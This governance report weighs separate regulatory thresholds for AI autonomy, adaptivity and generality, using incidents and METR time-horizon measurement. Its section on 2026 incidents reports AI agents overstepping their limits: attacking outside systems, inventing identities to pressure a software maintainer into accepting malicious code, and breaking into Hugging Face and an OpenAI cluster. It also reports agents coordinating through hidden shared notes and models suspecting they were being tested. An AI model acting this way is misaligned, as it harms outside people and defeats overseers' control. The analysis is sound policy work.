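# Should AI rules set separate thresholds for autonomy, adaptivity and generality?

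## What are autonomy, adaptivity and generality, and what is a threshold?

Governments set rules for advanced AI, and developers publish their own policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Most of these rules take effect when the computation used to train a model passes a set amount, or when tests show that the model has a skill that could do great harm. The developer must then take extra steps, such as testing the model further, tightening security or delaying release. Skill in one dangerous field, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, is called domain capability.

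Measuring an AI system's capability in one domain leaves out other properties. Suppose two systems are equally good at finding software flaws and score the same on a test of that skill. One answers a security engineer's questions and stops. The other works overnight without supervision, keeps notes that change how it does the job the next week, and can also draft contracts and book freight. Should a rule treat them differently? They differ in autonomy, adaptivity and generality, and people easily confuse each of these with a similar property.

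### Autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system can do, and for how long, without a person directing or checking it. The term covers both autonomous capability, which is what the system could do unsupervised if people let it, and permitted autonomy, which is how much unsupervised action the people deploying it allow.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) grade what an AI system can do separately from what it is allowed to do. They compare the system to an employee who is able to do a job but may still need a manager's approval first. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system able to run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where people set policies in advance and the agent decides and acts within them. The capability grade limits how high the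 permission grade can be. Reviewers then weigh the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it and who would answer for it, and lower the permission grade until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the application goes back for redesign.

A developer can also choose an agent's level of autonomy while holding everything else fixed. For example, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five versions of an agent that use the same model, tools and computer and receive the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries. As autonomy increases, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, and finally an observer.

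Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that an agent's autonomy in use depends on the permission users give it as well as on its capability. The paper reports usage data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas it would have jumped if capability were the only cause. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

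For comparison, Anthropic cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models at the time, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, succeeding half the time. This figure is a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The 45 minutes is the agent's own working time, and an agent may do an hour of human work in a few minutes, so the gap between the two figures is probably smaller than it looks. It still seems fair for Anthropic to conclude that people in that period allowed these models to do less than they could handle.

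The distinction matters when drafting a limit because a developer can test autonomous capability before release, but whoever deploys the system sets its permitted autonomy. The deployer can change it quickly by switching off an approval prompt.

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that autonomy shouldn't be described in levels. A plain language model takes an input and returns an output. An agent runs in a loop: the model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as its next input. They define autonomy as the step from plain model to agent. They have a point about the source of danger, because a small, old model in a loop with write access to a database can do things that a huge model confined to producing text cannot. But agents still differ in how long they run before a person checks on them, and the Claude Code figures measure that difference.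 The loop therefore seems better treated as the lowest level of a scale than as a reason not to have one.

An affordance is something a system's environment lets it do, such as query a database, use tools or reach the internet. Systems with more affordances often have more autonomy, but Feng and colleagues give two exceptions. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day in the background without supervision, and an agent with many tools may stop to ask its user before acting.

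### Adaptivity

Adaptivity is how much a system's behaviour changes through experience after release. The standard language model has very little, because its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, are set in training and stay fixed while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that this allows a government institute to test a model and assume that the public will get the same thing. Current language models are largely static mainly because a model that learns new tasks by changing its weights tends to get worse at its old ones. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, and the problem is called catastrophic forgetting.

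*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, defines adaptivity precisely. It describes a deployed system by an internal state *z*, which includes everything the system carries forward, such as earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories and weights. The system's answer to an input *x* is a random draw from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. In an adaptive system, *z* depends on what has happened to that particular copy. This kind of learning after release is called continual learning, and it can happen through the context (the text the model is currently processing), stored memory or changed weights.

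A model that learns a new task within one conversation is a marginal case for a rule on adaptivity. For example, a user might paste in the rules of an unfamiliar card game and find the model playing it passably ten minutes later. Pacchiardi and colleagues reasonably count this as the least persistent form of continual learning, since the model's behaviour changes from turn to turn. But the change disappears when the conversation ends, and at release a tester could already measure the model's ability to pick up a game from its rules. Changes that last from one conversation to the next are harder to test for, because they depend on experiences the system has not yet had when the tester sees it.

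Two other kinds of change fall outside the definition. The first is a deliberate change that someone can test, such as a developer releasing a new version or a customer retraining a model for a special purpose. The second is a gain in capability after release that comes from better tools rather than learning. Goemans and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

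There is some dispute over whether stored memory counts as adaptation. Osmond and Jego call it a myth that memory amounts to learning, since the model's weights stay the same. Technical work tends to be less strict, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) treats updates to context and updates to weights as two channels of the same adaptation. The broader usage makes more sense for a rule, because if saved notes change how an agent acts, its earlier safety test is out of date even if its weights haven't changed.

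### Generality

Generality is the range of tasks that a system does competently. It is separate from how well the system does any one of them. The program AlphaGo plays the game of Go superbly but can do nothing else. Early ChatGPT would attempt almost all tasks involving words, but it did many of them no better than an unskilled person.

Breadth and height are not completely separable, though, because "competently" implies a pass mark. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes a definition by Morris and colleagues in which breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. The Morris scheme offers several targets, including the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A system that looks broad at the 50th percentile may look narrow at the 99th, so a figure for generality means little unless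 the pass mark is given with it.

### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold is the level of a measured property at which a rule requires someone to act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds for advanced AI by the property being measured.

A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It classes models above that threshold as having "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A US executive order used 10²⁶ but is no longer in force (Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). Compute is a convenient first filter because developers can forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor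 guide to what a model can do once in use. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that matched larger reasoning models after researchers had it spend more computation on each answer.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Frontier safety frameworks, the policies developers publish to link levels of capability or risk to safeguards, usually rely on this kind of threshold to trigger those safeguards.

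Risk thresholds define how much expected harm is too much, in terms of likelihood and severity. Other industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable if it exceeds one in ten thousand per plant-year. For AI, a threshold might require that a model raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points.

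Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. Capability is closer than compute to what people care about, and risk is closer still, but each is also harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then traces how a capability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at about the level where the risk would become too high. The company then bases its release decisions mostly on the capability threshold. Direct estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for these decisions, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce low estimates.

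Autonomous capability fits this scheme easily, and the company policies that Koessler and colleagues surveyed in 2024 already listed autonomy alongside cyber and weapons skills. Permitted autonomy fits less well because it depends on the deployment, and the same model may have a great deal of it in one company and none in another. Adaptivity is also awkward because a level measured at release may be wrong six months later. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in 2024, leave room for such thresholds in principle, since they allow thresholds to rest on deployment contexts and other risk factors as well as on capabilities.

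### Profiles of AI agents

If several properties matter, one can score a system on each separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents on four properties, each from 0 to 5.

Their autonomy scale adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.2, the person in charge must stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time. At A.3, the system handles most tasks but relies on that person for critical decisions, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. They consider A.5 undesirable unless the system is well contained, reliably aligned with human aims and limited in what it can do.

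Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its surroundings. It depends on how much the agent can change and where it acts: in a simulation, in the real world through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. An agent that only observes scores E.0 in any setting. One with minor influence in a simulation scores E.1, and each step up in influence or toward direct physical action adds a point, up to E.5.

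Goal complexity starts at GC.1, where the agent pursues a single goal directly. At GC.4, it must break its goals into many subgoals and balance the goals against each other, and at GC.5 it generates its own goals. Generality starts at G.1, which covers one task, such as a single game. G.2 covers a family of related tasks, G.3 covers several different domains, and G.5 covers the full range of human cognitive work.

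They apply the scales to four systems, all of them old by now:

| Axis | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

Adaptivity is not one of the four. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention memory only as something that raises goal complexity, and *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the ability to adapt under goal complexity when it restates the scheme. An agent that no longer learns and one that learns every day could therefore have identical profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that profiles change as developers alter a system or its setting, so they call for regular reappraisal, but they give no way to record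 how changeable a system is.

Other schemes group these properties differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) has five dimensions, one of which is learning and adaptation, and it treats generality as part of that dimension. Zheng and colleagues mention adaptation only as part of their highest capability level. Regulators therefore have no agreed list of axes to adopt, and scoring the three properties separately needs its own justification.

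### Five familiar systems

The scores below are rough judgements that apply the definitions to a typical version of each system. The autonomy column refers to what the system can do when its users let it run on its own.

| System | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program with fixed rules | High: places orders with nobody approving each one | Low: the rules stay as written | Low: trades and does nothing else |
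| Pricing program that learns | Medium: changes prices within bounds that a manager sets | High: revises its strategy from sales results | Low: sets prices |
| Chatbot with fixed weights | Low: answers, then waits for the user | Low: keeps nothing after the conversation | High: handles many kinds of question |
| Coding agent with memory | High: carries out long tasks in many steps | Medium: saves notes, but its weights stay fixed | High: runs on a general model |
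| Model that designs genetic sequences | Low: returns a design on request | Low: the same model after every use | Low: works in one branch of biology |

Some of these ratings are debatable. If a user insists on approving every command, the coding agent's permitted autonomy falls to the chatbot's level. One could also rate the agent's generality as medium because people mostly use it for software, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the chatbot and the tool-using model in their table the same generality grade.

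The sequence model in the bottom row scores low on all three properties, but it might still help a malicious user design a pathogen. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the properties could replace tests of dangerous skill.

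## Has any one of the three caused harm without the other two?

If autonomy, adaptivity and generality only ever caused harm together, a threshold on one of them would be enough. Justifying separate thresholds therefore requires at least a few events in which a system high on one property and low on the other two caused harm.

A high score on one property and low scores on the other two don't show that the first property caused the harm, because an autonomous system can do harm for reasons unrelated to its autonomy. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. We can test the high-scoring property the same way, by supposing that it had been low, holding the rest of the case fixed, and asking what would have happened. For most events this is a thought experiment, but researchers reran parts of some incidents from 2026 with the details changed.

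The scores below are as rough as the earlier ones, but here autonomy means how much the system actually had during the incident, regardless of what its operating rules allowed.

| Case | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Generality | Harm if the leading property had been low? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's order router, 2012 | High | Low | Low | Very little |
| Uber's test vehicle, 2018 | High | Low | Low | Probably none |
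| Pricing programs that learn | Medium to high | High | Low | None in simulation, unclear at petrol stations |
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Medium | High | Medium | Some |
| ChatGPT and a salt substitute, 2025 | Low | Low | High | Probably none |
| Biological design models | Low | Low | Low | No property leads |
| UK AI Security Institute test, 2026 | High | Low to medium | High | Probably no attack with low autonomy |
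| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | High | Medium | High | Probably none with low autonomy |

### Autonomy in a trading program and a test car

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the market regulator's order against the firm, traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before, technicians had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last one. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003. That function was still on the eighth server, and a 2005 change had separated it from the counter it used to detect when an order was complete. When 212 ordinary orders reached this server, it kept sending out further orders,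 which resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second.

Nobody had to approve these trades, and no automatic control stopped them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the opening, but staff generally didn't read emails of that type.

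Knight's trading program is about as clear a case of harm from autonomy alone as real events are likely to offer. If it had needed a person's approval after every thousand trades, the first request would have come within a second and the loss would have been tiny. Generality and adaptivity played no part. The program could only route orders and would have failed any test of AI capability. Its behaviour changed because technicians changed its code, which a colleague could have checked.

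Knight Capital's router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, far too much for people to approve by hand. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking automatic controls, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

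In the second case, a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

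The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classed her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as Fortune (2019) reported from the findings. Uber had also set the car to turn off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. A human operator sat at the wheel, but Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the investigators' finding that she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

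Uber's operating rules permitted this car little autonomy, since the operator had to be ready to take over at any moment, but nobody was supervising it in the seconds before the crash. A regulator who judged the car's autonomy from those rules would therefore have got it wrong. An attentive driver would probably have braked or swerved in time, so the case passes the counterfactual test.

But better software would also have saved Herzberg. Uber told investigators that its later version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The crash happened only because no one was supervising the car and it met a situation it couldn't handle. A driving system that could handle more situations would have been safer, which is some evidence against limiting generality on the grounds that breadth is dangerous.

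### Adaptivity in pricing programs and Tay

Clean cases are harder to find for adaptivity. The best evidence comes from programs that learn what price to charge.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing firms that each let a learning program set prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. The situation here was the set of prices that the firms had charged recently. After each round, the program updates its estimate:

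*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, and the last term is the highest estimate for the new situation *s*′. The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight future profit gets. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random.

After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the rival cut its own price for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels keep prices high.

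The 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, gives field evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with only two stations, profit margins did not change when one station adopted the software, but they rose by 28% when both did. The rise took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. But the researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station altered its prices. They therefore could not check whether a given station's program learned at all.

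These programs also act autonomously, so they don't cleanly isolate the effect of adaptivity. In the simulations, nobody reviews a price before it takes effect. Review might not help, because a manager who approved each change would see profits rising and have little reason to object. Without learning, the simulated collusion disappears, because the programs begin with no strategy. The evidence from the petrol stations is less clear, since Brown and MacKay (2023) showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that even fixed rules can raise prices if they respond quickly to a rival's.

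The timing of a limit on adaptivity also matters. Once the simulated programs have learned to keep prices high, prices stay high even if their learning is switched off. A seller could also train a program in a simulator and release it with learning switched off. The program would then have low adaptivity but the same effect on customers.

Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is the standard example of a system that learned the wrong things from its users. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Lee also mentioned that some 40 million people were happily using XiaoIce, the company's chatbot in China.

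Tay is a weaker example than its fame suggests. Some of the worst posts came from users telling it to repeat what they typed, which a chatbot could do without learning anything. Tay also published its replies without anyone checking them first. Microsoft never released a technical account that would show how much of the damage came from learning.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, looks similar but is not a case of adaptivity. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that limited flattery.

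The behaviour came from user feedback, but OpenAI did the training before release and gave everyone the same version. Automated tests and small user trials of that version looked good, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers said the model seemed slightly off. A threshold for learning after release would not have helped, but a release test for flattery might have caught the problem.

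### Generality in conversation

A chatbot that only answers questions can do harm when someone acts on a bad answer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning.

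The chatbot had little autonomy, since the man bought and ate the bromide himself, and nothing in the case suggests that it had learned from him. A program that could only book flights would not have given him dietary advice, so in a loose sense generality caused harm without the other two. But generality explains only why he was asking a chatbot about his diet. The answer was bad because the model handled the subject poorly, which a narrow program can also do. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot built only to help with eating disorders, after users reported that it had given them weight-loss tips.

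The most serious claims about chatbots concern suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided what caused the death. The complaint centred on the boy's emotional attachment to a companion chatbot, which does not need a wide range of skills to inspire attachment. The case that generality has caused harm by itself is therefore the weakest of the three. Generality seems instead to increase the number of situations in which other faults can matter.

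### Biological design models

Models that design proteins or genetic sequences can be dangerous despite low scores on all three properties.

In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used these models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. When they built the designs in the laboratory, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses pose no threat to people, but a malicious user might want the same skill. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) studied a more direct risk in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous sequences. Working only on computers, the researchers used protein-design tools to rewrite known toxins and other hazardous proteins, and some of the screening programs missed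 many of the rewritten versions. The makers then improved their software, but about 3% of the versions most likely to work still got through.

Nobody is known to have caused harm this way, so it is a hazard rather than an incident. Limits on the three properties still could not replace tests of dangerous skill here, because lowering the scores further would not reduce the danger. Safeguards specific to biology could help, such as better screening of DNA orders, or leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, as the developers of the Evo genome models did. An autonomous agent could use a design model as a tool, but the high autonomy score would then belong to the agent.

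### When the properties combine

The incidents of 2026 involved agents that could work for hours or days and do many kinds of tasks. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested seven models in 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out the most the models could do.

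According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to place malicious code in a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

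With low autonomy, this attack would almost certainly have failed much earlier. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the security team noticed only when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. A person who had to approve each outgoing message would have seen one agent posing as several people. Generality also mattered, because a program that could only find software flaws could not have written persuasive messages to a stranger. Adaptivity mattered less because the model's weights were fixed, though one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

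Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the incident for AISI with simulated responses in place of the internet. They stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of its earlier work. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, the model still attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would do harm. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. The instruction prevented most of the attacks without reducing the model's autonomy.

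They also put eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. The share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider varied enormously:

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

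All eight models had the same kind of task and the same freedom to act, so permitted autonomy cannot explain the differences. Some of the differences must come from what each model could do and was inclined to do. The low figures are hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that their conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Even so, the spread suggests that a score for autonomy alone would not reliably predict this sort of behaviour.

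Anthropic has reported four other incidents that better show whether adaptivity was necessary. In each, a Claude model was told during a test that it had no internet access when in fact it did, and it broke into real systems. In the worst, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours and involved one copy of the model, which never tried to work with others. The models did any learning within a single task, so long unsupervised work and broad skill were enough to cause harm without lasting adaptation. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That would have removed an affordance without changing the models' autonomous capability.

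In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, agents did build on one another's experience. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in May, agents in training and test runs that the company meant to keep separate began leaving each other notes in a shared internal service. Later security tests included many exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In July, agents stuck on these exercises pooled their discoveries, got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Separately, they gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

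Each agent in this system had fixed weights during a test and started each task afresh, which suggests a low adaptivity score. But as a group, the agents kept what they had learned and got further each day. If the internal state *z* in Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition includes the shared notes, the system's adaptivity was at least medium. A tester who examined only one agent would have missed the group's adaptivity.

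In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage, and the rebuild erased the notes. Agents had set up a new message board by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training some agents to work in teams, and it became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Deleting the notes therefore did not remove the agents' tendency to write them, which was already in the weights. The intrusion would probably have been slower and smaller without the notes, because one agent used login details that another had found and shared. It would probably not have happened at all if a person had checked the agents' work every hour.

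Much of this rests on OpenAI's own account, which outside security advisers helped check. METR (2026) also investigated, but OpenAI set the period under review, which ended on 13 July, before the agents took control of the research cluster.

### How often, and how badly?

One good case, even a hand-picked one, is enough to show that a property can cause harm without the other two. Knight is such a case for autonomy. The pricing simulations come close for adaptivity, and the bromide case is weaker evidence for generality.

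Such cases can't show how often these harms happen. People hear about an automated system when it loses a lot of money or ends up in court, and nobody keeps a list of the routers and chatbots that have run for years without trouble. Some of the 2026 incidents can be counted against a total number of runs or transcripts, but those totals are unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The test was hard, with open internet access and no cyber filters, and some of the prompts wrongly led the agent to think there was no legitimate solution. When Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, it found the four incidents it already knew of and nothing else as severe. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they are weak evidence of what the models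 would have done with it. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

The cases are also a poor guide to how severe such harm could become. Knight's loss depended on how much it could trade in 45 minutes, and a faster or larger firm might have lost more. AISI admits that several of its cases came close to ending differently, and that human vigilance decided the outcome. A less suspicious maintainer might have accepted the code.

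## How is autonomy measured, and where could a limit be set?

Evaluators measure autonomous capability with tests, but researchers have to estimate permitted autonomy from records of how people use agents.

### How the time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of autonomous capability. It uses a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Each task has a clear goal and a program that checks the result.

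METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the model will get. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, because one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average.

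The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the whole process at one to two weeks or more. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of a task and *p*(*t*) is the model's predicted chance of completing it. The number *h* is the 50% horizon, since a task of length *h* makes the fraction equal to one half. The steepness *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the length of task that the model completes at any chosen success rate *p*:

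*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*b*)

For an imaginary model with *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 0.8, the horizon at an 80% success rate is about 1.4 hours, because (0.2/0.8)^1.25 is about 0.18. At a 99% success rate, the horizon shrinks to 92 seconds, because (0.01/0.99)^1.25 is about 0.0032. The table adds two other values of *b*.

| Success rate | Horizon if *b* = 0.6 | Horizon if *b* = 0.8 | Horizon if *b* = 1 |
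|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 1.4 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 12 minutes | 31 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 14 seconds | 92 seconds | 4.8 minutes |

A limit stated in hours therefore means little unless it also specifies a success rate. A rule for models with a time horizon of at least four hours would cover this model if the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%.

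The right success rate depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A hospital that wants to leave an agent alone with its appointment system should use the 99% horizon or a stricter one, because it needs failures to be rare. A high failure rate is much less reassuring if someone might use an agent to break into networks, because an attacker can try again. The imaginary model with *b* = 0.8 would complete a 45-hour task one time in five, and ten independent attempts would give it an 89% chance of at least one success.

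A model's repeated attempts at a task are not independent, though. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would have helped only with that last group.

The 99% figures are also extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to measure reliably how long people take on those. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate. If one task in fifty were impossible because of a mistake in its setup, a perfect model would score only 98%.

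The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If the 50% horizon is 8 hours, this model puts the 99% horizon at about seven minutes rather than 92 seconds. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. When Nguyen and Fithian relaxed that assumption, they found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

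### The latest figures and their margins of error

In early 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises against taking the 12 hours literally because the suite has few very long tasks and the figures for how long those tasks take humans are more often guesses.

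The shortage of long tasks soon became worse. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, because it had too few hard tasks.

In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on tests of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main result, which is that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. But most of the figures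 for how long people take on tasks in the new suite are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive.

METR sometimes judges a new model without using a time horizon. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

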